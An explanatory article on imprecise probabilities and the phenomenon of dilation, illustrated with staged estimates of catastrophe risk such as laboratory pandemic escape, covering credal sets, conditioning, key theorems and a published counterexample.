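# Dilation of imprecise probabilities: how learning about one stage of a catastrophe can widen the estimate of the whole

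## What are imprecise probabilities, and how is a catastrophe split into stages?

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 10 to 20 percent, used when the evidence does not support a single number. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers all use such ranges. The idea goes back at least to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 called it "unphilosophical" to tie the strength of an expectation to any numerical standard, though most of the mathematics is only a few decades old. One way ranges behave differently from single numbers is dilation, in which new evidence widens a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Dilation matters to anyone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe by studying its stages separately.

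### Why someone might report a range

Standard Bayesian theory represents a rational person's opinion about an event by one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, for which a single number seems hard to justify. Someone who says 0.75 will struggle to explain why it is not 0.7497.

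Often the problem is that experts disagree. Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection records from high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory-year that such a laboratory starts a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, accounted for the special precautions in his own influenza research, and concluded that a pandemic would result once in 33 billion years. Daniel Rozell compares the two estimates in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Even a single institution can produce widely different estimates. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of an escape from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at over 70 percent across 50 years, and later at 0.11 percent. According to *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, the National Research Council committee that reviewed the second figure rejected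 it because it relied on overly optimistic assumptions.

Averaging the probabilities given by a group's members can lose a judgment they all share. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. The first expert then gives a probability of 1/9 that both events occur, and the second gives 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 0.28. But the averaged probability of each single event is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4 for the pair. The averages therefore imply a connection between the events that neither expert believes in. Reporting both opinions instead of their average avoids this.

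Thin evidence is another reason to use a range. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has good grounds for a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may also say 1/2, because nothing favours either side. With ranges, they can show this difference in evidence, since the first person can report exactly 1/2 and the second can report 0 to 1.

As defenders of single numbers point out, the two people should respond differently to more tosses. One more head should barely change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a good deal. This doesn't explain why someone might sensibly prefer to bet on the first coin. A wide range is also not a reliable sign of scant evidence, since two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other produce one too.

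The economist Daniel Ellsberg published a famous illustration of the preference for known odds in 1961. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices if the bettor is maximising expected winnings, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability is right, explains the pattern, because in each pair people choose the bet whose odds they know. Some later experiments found such choices less common than textbooks suggest.

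### Credal sets, and how to update them

A probability function assigns a number to every event under discussion, following the ordinary rules of probability. The usual way to make a range precise is to use a credal set, which contains every probability function that a person or group regards as compatible with the evidence. The set is like a committee in which each member assigns an exact probability to every event. The lower probability of an event is the smallest number any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The spread between the two shows the ambiguity. If every function in the set agrees about an event, the two are equal and the event has an ordinary probability.

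Writers use the term "credal set" slightly differently. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, reserves it for sets that contain every weighted average of their members. Adding the averages doesn't change the lower or upper probability of any event, but it does add functions like the one with 5/18 above, so many writers allow any set of probability functions.

To learn something is to update every function in the set by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, which divides the probability of both things happening by the probability of what one has learned:

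P(X given F) = P(X and F) / P(F)

This update is called conditioning. It leaves out any function that gave the finding F a probability of zero, because updating it would mean dividing by zero. The new range runs from the smallest to the largest of the updated probabilities.

In an invented example, three doctors give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that a sick laboratory worker has caught the virus under study, so the lower probability of infection is 0.2 and the upper is 0.8. They agree that 90 percent of infected people and 10 percent of uninfected people test positive. For the first doctor, "infected and positive" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and "uninfected and positive" has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A positive test therefore has probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the probability of infection given a positive test is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The other rows are calculated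 in the same way.

| Doctor | Infection, before the test | Positive test | Infection, given a positive test | Infection, given a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

A positive result moves the range from 0.20–0.80 to 0.69–0.97, and a negative one moves it to 0.03–0.31. Either way, the new range is less than half as wide.

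The doctors had to work with the probability functions themselves, because the range of 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't show how infection and test results are related. Wheeler makes the same point with a soup can that may land upright, upside down or on its side. He constructs two credal sets that give each outcome the same lower and upper probabilities. Landing on the side can be up to 0.45 more probable than landing upside down in one set, but at most 0.35 more probable in the other. So two people can report the same ranges while holding different opinions, and new evidence may then lead them to report different ranges.

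The range sometimes measures how far people are from finding the one true function in the set, but there can also be a range when no single function is the true one. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give the example of a poll before an election with two candidates. The lower figure for Smith is the share of voters who have pledged to vote for Smith, and the upper figure is the share who have not pledged to vote for the opponent. The gap consists of undecided voters. A more careful pollster would find the same gap, because there is no exact level of support to discover.

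### When the link between two events is unknown

A range can also arise when every number on the table is exact. Suppose someone knows the probability of X and the probability of Y but has no idea whether the two tend to occur together. The probability that both occur then satisfies

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

The upper limit holds because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does. The lower limit holds because, if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. Otherwise they need not overlap, so the lower limit is 0.

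Pedersen and Wheeler consider two events, X and Y, that each have probability 1/2. If X and Y always occur together, the probability of both is 1/2. If each occurs only when the other does not, it is 0. Independence would give 1/4, but a person who writes down 1/4 has assumed independence without evidence for it. The evidence supports only the range from 0 to 1/2. In their view, such ranges are not exotic, because they arise simply from a missing piece of information.

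### Splitting a catastrophe into stages

The missing piece is a conditional probability. If someone knows how probable Y is once X has happened, the probability of both follows exactly. Rearranging the rule for conditioning gives the chain rule, here for a catastrophe C that consists of a first stage A and a second stage B:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Let A be a dangerous outbreak, B its growth into a global catastrophe, and C the event that both occur. Take P(A) = 0.15 and P(B given A) = 0.5. Then P(C) = 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. In a thousand repetitions, there would be 150 outbreaks on average, and 75 of those outbreaks would grow into a catastrophe. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real risk.

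A catastrophe described as stages that must all occur is a chain. The probabilities in a longer chain can be multiplied in the same way, provided that each is conditional on all the earlier stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a six-stage chain for a biological attack and point out that the product of these conditional probabilities is exact, without assuming that the stages are independent. A team with the skill to get through one laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next, so multiplying the unconditional probabilities would be wrong. Although the formula is exact, Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

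People also find conditional probabilities hard to judge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI using a chain of premises. He warned that it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already come true, so people may treat the steps as less connected than they are. He added that the estimate may depend too much on the number of steps, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability. Ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, and the total risk is higher if there are others.

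Researchers still use this form. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) started with a yearly chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent that research on dangerous pathogens leads to a pandemic. They multiplied it by a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends in human extinction or something comparable, which gave a yearly risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, and all of the spread comes from the first stage, because they gave the second a single number. They called that number "somewhat arbitrary", so the range probably understates how uncertain the second stage is.

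One advantage of splitting a catastrophe into stages is that different people can study different stages. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, began every simulated epidemic with one infected laboratory worker, so they did not need to know how often workers become infected in the first place. Without routine testing, 42 percent of the simulations reached 50 or more infections within 100 days.

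It seems natural that learning more about any stage should improve the estimate of the whole. If experts gave A a range instead of the single value 0.15, and all of them kept P(B given A) at 0.5, the range for C would be half as wide as the range for A, so anything that narrowed the range for A would also narrow the range for C. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 1995 of the "more familiar 'shrinking'" that comes with shared evidence, a remark that reappears in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. Pedersen and Wheeler describe the traditional view that new information should reduce ignorance unless it is irrelevant, in which case the estimate should not change. On that view, a study of dangerous outbreaks should either narrow the range for the whole catastrophe or leave it unchanged.

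## How can a range widen whatever is learned?

Two tosses of a fair coin are enough to break the traditional rule, as shown by the standard example, from the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The first toss is ordinary. The second may depend on how the first landed, but nobody knows how strongly or in which direction. For example, the person tossing the coin might have a trick for copying or reversing the first result. Each toss on its own still has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads.

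Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. As with any two events of probability 1/2 whose connection is unknown, x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The credal set therefore contains functions with every value of x in that range. All of them assign probability 1/2 to heads on the second toss.

Suppose the first toss lands heads. The rule for conditioning gives

P(second heads given first heads) = x / (1/2) = 2x

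which can be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose the first toss lands tails instead. The second toss lands heads with probability 1/2 overall, and x of that belongs to the case where both land heads, so "tails, then heads" has probability 1/2 − x. Dividing by the probability of tails on the first toss gives

P(second heads given first tails) = (1/2 − x) / (1/2) = 1 − 2x

which can also be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who began with exactly 1/2 ends up with the widest possible range, whichever way the first toss lands.

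Pedersen and Wheeler explain the result with two opposite hypotheses at the ends of the credal set. If the tosses always match, a thousand pairs would contain about 500 of two heads and 500 of two tails. If they always differ, about 500 pairs would be heads then tails and 500 tails then heads. Either way, the second toss lands heads about 500 times, so the hypotheses agree on its probability before the first toss. Once the first toss is known, one hypothesis makes heads on the second certain and the other makes it impossible.

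| P(both heads) | How the tosses are related | Second heads, after heads | Second heads, after tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They always differ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/8 | They differ three times in four | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | They are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | They always match | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The effect occurs even without complete ignorance. If observers were sure that x lay between 0.2 and 0.3, seeing the first toss would still widen their estimate from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

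Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman gave a more worrying example in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). A physician tells a patient that the probability of a fatal disease is 1/2, and that there will be a blood test tomorrow. Whatever the test shows, the physician's probability for the disease will range from 0 to 1. Seidenfeld and Wasserman asked whether the patient should allow the test, and whether it could be rational to pay to avoid it.

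The coin arithmetic applies here if half of such patients test positive and nobody knows whether a positive result indicates disease or health. The three doctors who tested the laboratory worker, by contrast, agreed on what a positive result meant. Real blood tests are rarely as hard to interpret as the physician's, because laboratories try them on people whose condition they already know.

### What counts as dilation

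A partition is a list of possible findings of which exactly one will turn out true, such as "heads" and "tails". A partition dilates an event X if, for every finding F on the list,

lower P(X given F) < lower P(X) ≤ upper P(X) < upper P(X given F)

The new range extends beyond the old one at both ends, whichever finding turns out to be true. Every finding must also have a lower probability above zero, so that every function in the set can be updated.

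The event's probability can start as a range rather than a single number. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, by the philosophers Rush Stewart and Michael Nielsen, includes a case in which two people begin with different opinions about X. One gives the finding F a probability of 0.38 and the other gives it 0.61.

| | X, before | X, given F | X, given not F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
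| Second person | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Range | 0.21–0.31 | 0.03–0.33 | 0.03–0.48 |

The upper end of the range barely moves after F but moves a long way after "not F". Both cases count as dilation, because the definition sets no minimum for how far the range must widen.

It is much more ordinary for a range to widen after only one of the possible results. Suppose two doctors give a worker without symptoms a 5 and a 10 percent chance of infection, and use the same test as the three doctors. A positive result moves them to about 32 and 50 percent, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 18. A negative result moves them to about 0.6 and 1.2 percent, and the gap almost disappears. With dilation, the doctors would know before the test that any result would leave them further apart. Here only a positive result does that, and both doctors think a negative result is much more likely.

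Papers define "dilation" slightly differently. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, use it when, whatever the finding, the new range contains the old one and extends beyond it at one or both ends. They use "strict dilation" when both ends always move outwards. Pedersen and Wheeler call this stricter condition "dilation" and name three weaker ones.

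| Name | What must be true of the new range |
|---|---|
| Near dilation | It contains the old range after every finding, and each time extends beyond it at one end or both |
| Pseudo-dilation | It contains the old range after every finding, and extends beyond it after at least one |
| Weak dilation | It contains the old range after every finding, but may equal it every time |

Weak dilation need not involve any loss of precision. A coin toss that everyone regards as unrelated to X weakly dilates X, because it leaves the range unchanged. Near dilation is more important for small risks, because a range that starts at 0 cannot extend downwards and so can never meet the both-ends condition, even if every possible finding would raise its upper end. Walley's coin also gives near dilation if observers know that the second toss never tends to go against the first. Then x lies between 1/4 and 1/2,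 and the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 1/2 to 1 if the first toss lands heads and from 0 to 1/2 if it lands tails.

The opposite effect, in which a range shrinks whatever the finding, is called "contraction" in Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) and "constriction" in *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023).

### Agreeing now and disagreeing later

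Dilation can look like a sign that someone is reasoning badly. If a person knows that tomorrow's range will be 0 to 1 whatever happens, why not adopt it today? For a single probability function, the law of total probability rules out predictable changes of this kind:

P(X) = P(F) × P(X given F) + P(not F) × P(X given not F)

Under any single probability function, the current probability of an event is the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each finding is. The probability therefore can't fall after every finding, because the average would then be lower than the current probability. This holds for every function in Walley's example, since 2x and 1 − 2x average to 1/2 whatever x is.

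Under any single probability function, the current probability of an event equals its expected probability after learning, but the ends of a range need not follow this rule. The lower probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2 at the start and 0 after either result of the first toss. The 0 comes from the function under which the tosses always differ if the first toss lands heads, and from the function under which they always match if it lands tails. No single function falls to 0 in both cases, so the range widens predictably even though no function in it changes predictably.

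In some infinite cases, a single probability function can violate the law of total probability, a failure mathematicians call non-conglomerability. An experimenter could then know in advance that an estimate would go up, whatever the experiment showed. Stewart and Nielsen suggest that this may seem odd because people have poor intuitions about infinite sets. That explanation doesn't work for dilation, because dilation can occur with only two possible findings.

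The credal set is easier to picture as a group of people. Let A be the dangerous outbreak from the two-stage catastrophe, and let E be the finding that laboratories report more accidents next year than this year. Two analysts both give A a probability of 0.15 and E a probability of 1/2. One thinks that more reports mean more careless work, and would move to 0.20 for A after E and to 0.10 otherwise. The other thinks that more reports mean staff have become more willing to admit mistakes, and would move to 0.10 after E and to 0.20 otherwise. Each analyst's two figures average 0.15, as the law of total probability requires. The analysts agree today but will be 0.10 apart whether or not E occurs, because they interpret the same reports in opposite ways.

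When two people start with different probabilities, the one who started higher may also end up lower, as happens after F in Stewart and Nielsen's example. After "not F" they keep their order and move further apart, from 0.31 and 0.21 to 0.48 and 0.03. Stewart and Nielsen prove that whenever a finite partition dilates an event for two people, they must keep their order and move further apart after at least one finding. If they changed order after every finding, the person who started lower would always end up above both starting probabilities. That person's probability would then rise whatever happened, which would violate the law of total probability.

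Stewart and Nielsen think dilation is less strange in a group, since people's opinions often diverge even when they share evidence. It remains stranger in one person with an imprecise probability. Each analyst has a definite opinion both before and after the accident reports, but a single person who thinks the evidence allows both readings of the reports starts with a definite opinion and ends with only a range.

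But that person was already uncertain about the probability that the two tosses would match. In Walley's example, two heads has probability x, and so does two tails. The probability of a match is therefore 2x, which ranges from 0 to 1 before anyone tosses the coin. Once the first toss has landed heads, the second lands heads exactly when the tosses match, so the probability that it lands heads has the same range.

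Stewart and Nielsen produce the same effect with an event G, to which one person gives a probability of 0.1 and another gives 0.9. Both regard a coin toss as fair and unrelated to G. A statement X is true if the coin lands heads and G occurs, or if it lands tails and G does not occur. Before the toss, both people give X a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 despite disagreeing about G, because heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin lands heads, X is true exactly when G occurs, so their probabilities for X become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, X is true exactly when G does not occur, so their probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1.

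The statistician Constantinos Goutis argued in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 paper that conditioning reveals imprecision already present in the joint probabilities, which are the probabilities of events occurring together. He compared the probability of one event to a projection of the joint probabilities, which can be a single point even when they are imprecise. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed and described dilation as a way to diagnose this imprecision.

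### How the effect came to light

Dilation first attracted attention in a discussion of free evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that people who use single probabilities and maximise expected utility never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Seidenfeld and the philosopher Isaac Levi, who both worked with sets of probabilities, pointed out to Good that dilation was a difficulty for this argument. Good replied in 1974 in a short article, "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous", which Pedersen and Wheeler identify as the first published record of the effect.

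Other researchers then found dilation in statistical work. According to Wasserman and Seidenfeld, Lavine noted it in a 1987 doctoral thesis, in predictions that used the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann found it in 1990 while studying how to handle uncertainty in expert systems, which are computer programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. They suggested not gathering the information that would cause dilation.

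Walley's book followed in 1991, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993, with theorems linking dilation to uncertainty about how events depend on each other. A year later they wrote that real examples existed but nobody had a measure of how often dilation affected the events people cared about. They advised statisticians who used sets of probabilities not to worry for the time being, but also not to dismiss the effect as unimportant. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used an example with a painted coin to argue that dilation counts against imprecise probabilities altogether.

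## Under what conditions does dilation occur?

Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in a 1993 paper that dilation occurs only when people, or probability functions, differ on what a finding means. The two analysts, for example, read the accident reports in opposite ways. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found a stronger condition that guarantees dilation. Many cases meet the first condition but not the second, and a simple rule that two philosophers proposed for all of them in 2014 turned out to be false.

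### Evidence for and evidence against

A ratio measures how a probability function connects the catastrophe C with a finding E:

S(C, E) = P(C and E) / (P(C) × P(E))

Since P(C and E) / P(E) is the probability of C given E, S is the factor by which learning E multiplies the probability of C. E is evidence for C if S is above 1 and evidence against C if S is below 1, and the two are independent if S is exactly 1. The ratio applies to any event, including the outbreak A. For the analyst whose probability of A goes from 0.15 to 0.20 when reports rise, S(A, E) is 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.33, and for the analyst whose probability goes to 0.10, it is about 0.67.

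Seidenfeld and Wasserman called the set of functions with S = 1 the surface of independence. E supports C for the functions on one side of the surface and counts against C for those on the other. If every function in a credal set lies on the surface, learning E leaves each function's probability for C unchanged, so the range for C stays the same. Pedersen and Wheeler complain that critics of imprecise probability often overlook this and describe mysterious cases of dilation between events that the critics have also declared independent.

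Suppose that a list of findings dilates C. Let p be a function that gives C its lowest probability after the finding E, and let q be one that gives C its highest. Theorem 2.2 of the 1993 paper states that

S(C, E) < 1 under p, and S(C, E) > 1 under q

The proof for p takes one line:

p(C given E) = lower P(C given E) < lower P(C) ≤ p(C)

The strict inequality is part of the definition of dilation, and the last step holds because no function in the set gives C a probability below C's lower probability. Conditioning on E therefore reduces p's probability for C, so S is below 1 for p. The same argument, with upper probabilities and the inequalities reversed, shows that S is above 1 for q.

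By Theorem 2.1, if the credal set contains all weighted averages of its members, then for every finding E on the list it must also contain a function with S(C, E) = 1. As the mixture shifts from all p to all q, the difference P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E) changes smoothly from negative to positive, so it must equal zero for some mixture. For the two analysts, this happens halfway, where their probabilities for "A and E", 0.10 and 0.05, average to 0.075, which equals 0.15 × 0.5.

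These results rule out dilation in some common situations. The three doctors who tested the laboratory worker agreed on the accuracy of the test, so a positive result was evidence of infection for all of them. A test like that cannot dilate the probability of infection, however much the doctors disagree beforehand. A list of possible findings also cannot dilate C if one of them would settle whether C happens. If a finding E proved that C would happen, every function would give C a probability of 1, so the lower probability would not fall.

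Theorem 2.3 gives the condition that guarantees dilation. For every finding E, at least one of the functions that give C its lower probability must have S(C, E) < 1, and at least one of those that give C its upper probability must have S(C, E) > 1. If p is now a function of the first sort, then

lower P(C given E) ≤ p(C given E) < p(C) = lower P(C)

so the bottom of the range falls. The top rises for the same reason.

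When C starts with an exact probability, the theorems together determine whether it dilates. Every function then assigns C the same probability, which is both its lower and its upper probability. If there are only two possible findings, E and "not E", C dilates exactly when E raises its probability under one function and lowers it under another. "Not E" needs no separate check, since it must change the probability of C in the opposite direction under each of those functions. Walley's coin tosses and the two analysts are both examples.

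When C starts with a range of probabilities, the condition in Theorem 2.3 is demanding. With two possible findings, it requires two functions that share the lowest starting probability of C, with E raising that probability under one and lowering it under the other, and another such pair at the highest starting probability. Dilation can occur without these pairs, as it did for the two people in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* who started at 0.31 and 0.21, with only one person at each end of the range.

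### Why opposite readings are not enough

If the two analysts start from different probabilities for A and nothing else changes, a rise in accident reports still raises the first analyst's probability by 0.05 and lowers the second's by 0.05.

| First analyst, before | Second analyst, before | Range after E | Range after not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.10–0.20 |
| 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.08–0.22 |
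| 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.06–0.24 |

The range dilates in the first two rows but not in the last, where a rise in reports shrinks it from 0.11–0.19 to 0.14–0.16. The last row is a case of one-outcome widening, in which the range widens after only one of the two findings.

Yet the last row meets the conditions in both Theorem 2.1 and Theorem 2.2. After E, the lowest probability belongs to the analyst who fell from 0.19 to 0.14, for whom E is evidence against an outbreak. The highest belongs to the analyst who rose from 0.11 to 0.16. The theorems compare each analyst's new probability with that analyst's old one, but dilation depends on the ends of the old range. The new minimum of 0.14 is below that analyst's starting point of 0.19 but above the old minimum of 0.11.

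Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out the general rule for two functions that depart from independence by equal amounts in opposite directions. Dilation occurs if the uncertainty about how the events are connected is large enough compared with the uncertainty about the event itself. In the table, the analysts must each move by more than the gap between them, so a move of 0.05 is enough when the gap is 0.04 but not when it is 0.08. Experts who agree about a risk but disagree about what a new finding would mean are therefore more exposed to dilation than experts who already disagree about the risk.

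### The exact condition, and a failed simplification

Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 paper also contains a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when there are two possible findings. Let p and q again be functions that give C its lowest and highest probabilities after a finding E. Dilation occurs if and only if, for each of the two findings,

S(C, E) under p < lower P(C) / p(C)

and

S(C, E) under q > upper P(C) / q(C)

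The fraction in the first line is at most 1, because p(C) cannot be below the lower probability. Under p, E must therefore be strong enough evidence against C to reduce the probability of C from p(C) to below the old lower probability. In the last row of the table, S is 0.14 / 0.19, or about 0.74, but it would have to be below 0.11 / 0.19, or about 0.58.

Multiplying both sides of the first line by p(C) turns it back into "the new lower probability is below the old one", so the condition nearly restates the definition. It shows how strong the evidence has to be, but using it requires finding p and q, and anyone who has found them can compare the two ranges directly.

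If a list of findings dilates C, then each finding E on the list is evidence against C under all functions close enough to the bottom of the new range, and evidence for C under all functions close enough to the top. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) stated that the converse also holds, aiming to replace what they called a "hodgepodge" of earlier results with a single characterisation. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that the converse is false, using an example made up of two functions and all their weighted averages.

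| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| C and E | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| C without E | 1/2 | 1/24 |
| E without C | 1/3 | 1/24 |
| Neither | 1/24 | 17/24 |
| C, before | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| C given E | 3/11 | 5/6 |
| C given not E | 12/13 | 1/18 |

Learning E raises the lower probability of C from 1/4 to 3/11, so there is no dilation. But the 2014 condition holds. The function that gives C its lowest probability after E has dropped from 5/8 to 3/11, and the function that gives the highest has risen from 1/4 to 5/6. After "not E" the two functions swap places, and again the lower one has fallen and the higher one has risen, as the condition requires. Weighted averages close to either function move in the same direction as that function.

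Nielsen and Stewart traced the mistake to one step in the proof. The argument needed a function whose probability for C after E was close to the bottom of the new range, but the proof used one whose probability for C before E was close to that value. In terms of the 1994 condition, this amounts to assuming that the same function is at the bottom of both the old range and the new one. S would then only have to be less than 1. In the counterexample, S is about 0.44 for the first function, but it would have to be below 0.4.

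Nielsen and Stewart had sent their example to the two philosophers, who accepted it and published a repair before the criticism itself appeared in print. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, changed the ratio so that it compares each function with the old range instead of with itself. For a finite list of findings, dilation occurs exactly when every function p close enough to the bottom of the new range satisfies

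p(C and E) / (lower P(C) × p(E)) < 1

and every function close enough to the top has a ratio above 1 when the upper probability of C takes the place of the lower. They described the repair as minor, and the change to the formula is small. The failure of the old version was not confined to near misses, though. The analysts who start at 0.11 and 0.19 also meet the 2014 condition, and a rise in accident reports cuts their range to a quarter of its width.

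The 2019 paper also points out that dilation can occur in only one direction. In the counterexample, learning about C dilates E, but not vice versa. The range for E widens from about 0.25 to 0.46 to 0.20 to 0.83 if C occurs, and to 0.06 to 0.89 if C does not. The original ratio S is the same whichever event comes first, so S alone is not enough to tell which of the two will dilate.

None of this affects the 1993 theorems, which Nielsen and Stewart list among the known results, or the 1994 condition. Dilation still requires opposite readings of the evidence, but opposite readings at the two ends of the new range turned out not to be sufficient.

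### Can a different credal set prevent dilation?

Another theorem from 1993, number 2.4, limits how far a careful choice of credal set can prevent dilation. Suppose that some event G has a range of probabilities rather than an exact one, and that the range excludes 0 and 1. Suppose also that we add a fair coin and a second coin whose bias we can choose, and that every function in the credal set treats the coins as independent of G and of each other. Then, for some choice of bias, tossing the fair coin dilates some event.

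The fair coin was enough in the earlier example from *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, where G had a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. That worked because 1/2 lies between the two numbers. If G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the second coin can shift the range. Let it land heads with probability 3/8, and let H be the event that G occurs or the second coin lands heads, or both. If g is the probability of G, then

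P(H) = 1 − (1 − g) × 5/8

which runs from 0.4375 to 0.5625. As in that example, let X be true if the fair coin lands heads and H occurs, or if neither happens. Tossing the fair coin then dilates X from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.4375 to 0.5625.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld concluded that a theory that allows fair coins but forbids dilation cannot allow ranges of probability. Anyone who uses imprecise probabilities therefore has to accept that some events dilate. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone will care about these events, and X is plainly artificial. How easily more natural events dilate depends on the form of the credal set.

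Statisticians often start from a single base function, P0, and surround it with others in case it is wrong. In an ε-contamination set, every function has the form

(1 − ε) × P0 + ε × Q

where ε is a small number and Q can be any probability function at all. Take ε = 0.1, and suppose that under P0 the events C and E each have a probability of 1/2 and are independent. The lowest probability for C is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, when Q gives C no probability, and the highest is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

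C is least probable given E when Q puts all its weight on "E without C". Then "C and E" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and E has a probability of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the probability of C given E is 0.225 / 0.55, or about 0.409. If Q instead puts all its weight on "C and E", the probability is 0.325 / 0.55, or about 0.591. By symmetry, the range given "not E" is the same. So the range for C widens from 0.45–0.55 to about 0.409–0.591 whether we learn E or "not E".

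Other kinds of set can start with the same base function and the same range. A total variation set contains every function that differs from P0 by no more than a fixed amount on any event. In a pari-mutuel set, the upper probability of an event is its base probability times a fixed factor, capped at 1. A density ratio set contains every function made by reweighting the possible outcomes so that no outcome's weight is more than k times any other's.

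| Credal set | C, before | C, after E or after not E |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, k = 11/9 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.409–0.591 |
| Pari-mutuel, factor 1.1 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.389–0.611 |
| Total variation, at most 0.05 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.40–0.60 |

Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, found a common rule for the three sets that dilate. When there are two possible findings, and apart from cases in which some lower probabilities are zero, C dilates if P0's updated probability stays inside the old range whichever finding occurs. Dilation therefore occurs only when the evidence is weak. If P0 moved to 0.7 after E and to 0.3 otherwise, the ε-contamination range after E would be about 0.573 to 0.755, which is wider than the old range but is not a dilation because it lies entirely above it.

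Independence under every function prevents dilation, but independence under P0 encourages it, because Q is free to link C and E in either direction. If they are independent under P0, even a little contamination produces some functions for which E raises the probability of C and others for which E lowers it. If P0 links them strongly, a small amount of contamination cannot reverse the link. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that a continuous distribution always has independent events, so an ε-contamination set built around such a distribution will dilate some event, however small ε is.

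Density ratio sets behave differently because of the way they limit the weights. The odds of C are its probability divided by the probability of "not C". Giving weight k to every outcome in which C occurs, and weight 1 to the rest, multiplies the base odds by k, which is the most that the set allows. Doing the opposite divides them by k. So the odds run from

(base odds of C) / k to k × (base odds of C)

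Once E is known, only the outcomes in which E occurs still matter, and the same limit on the weights applies to them. The new odds therefore run from

(base odds of C given E) / k to k × (base odds of C given E)

The finding multiplies both ends of the range by the same number, so they rise or fall together and the set never dilates.

This is true for any k. With k = 9, the range for C would run from 0.1 to 0.9 and still not dilate, while an ε-contamination set with ε = 0.001 would. Wasserman and Seidenfeld write that the shape of the set matters, not its size. They also showed that among sets built symmetrically around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, only density ratio sets never dilate.

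This immunity doesn't contradict Theorem 2.4, because a density ratio set with k above 1 gives a range of probabilities to every event whose base probability is strictly between 0 and 1, including the toss of a coin. If we add a coin that is fair and independent under every function in the set, the result is no longer a density ratio set, and the theorem applies. Keeping this immunity therefore means giving up exact probabilities even for coins and dice, where the evidence for them is best.

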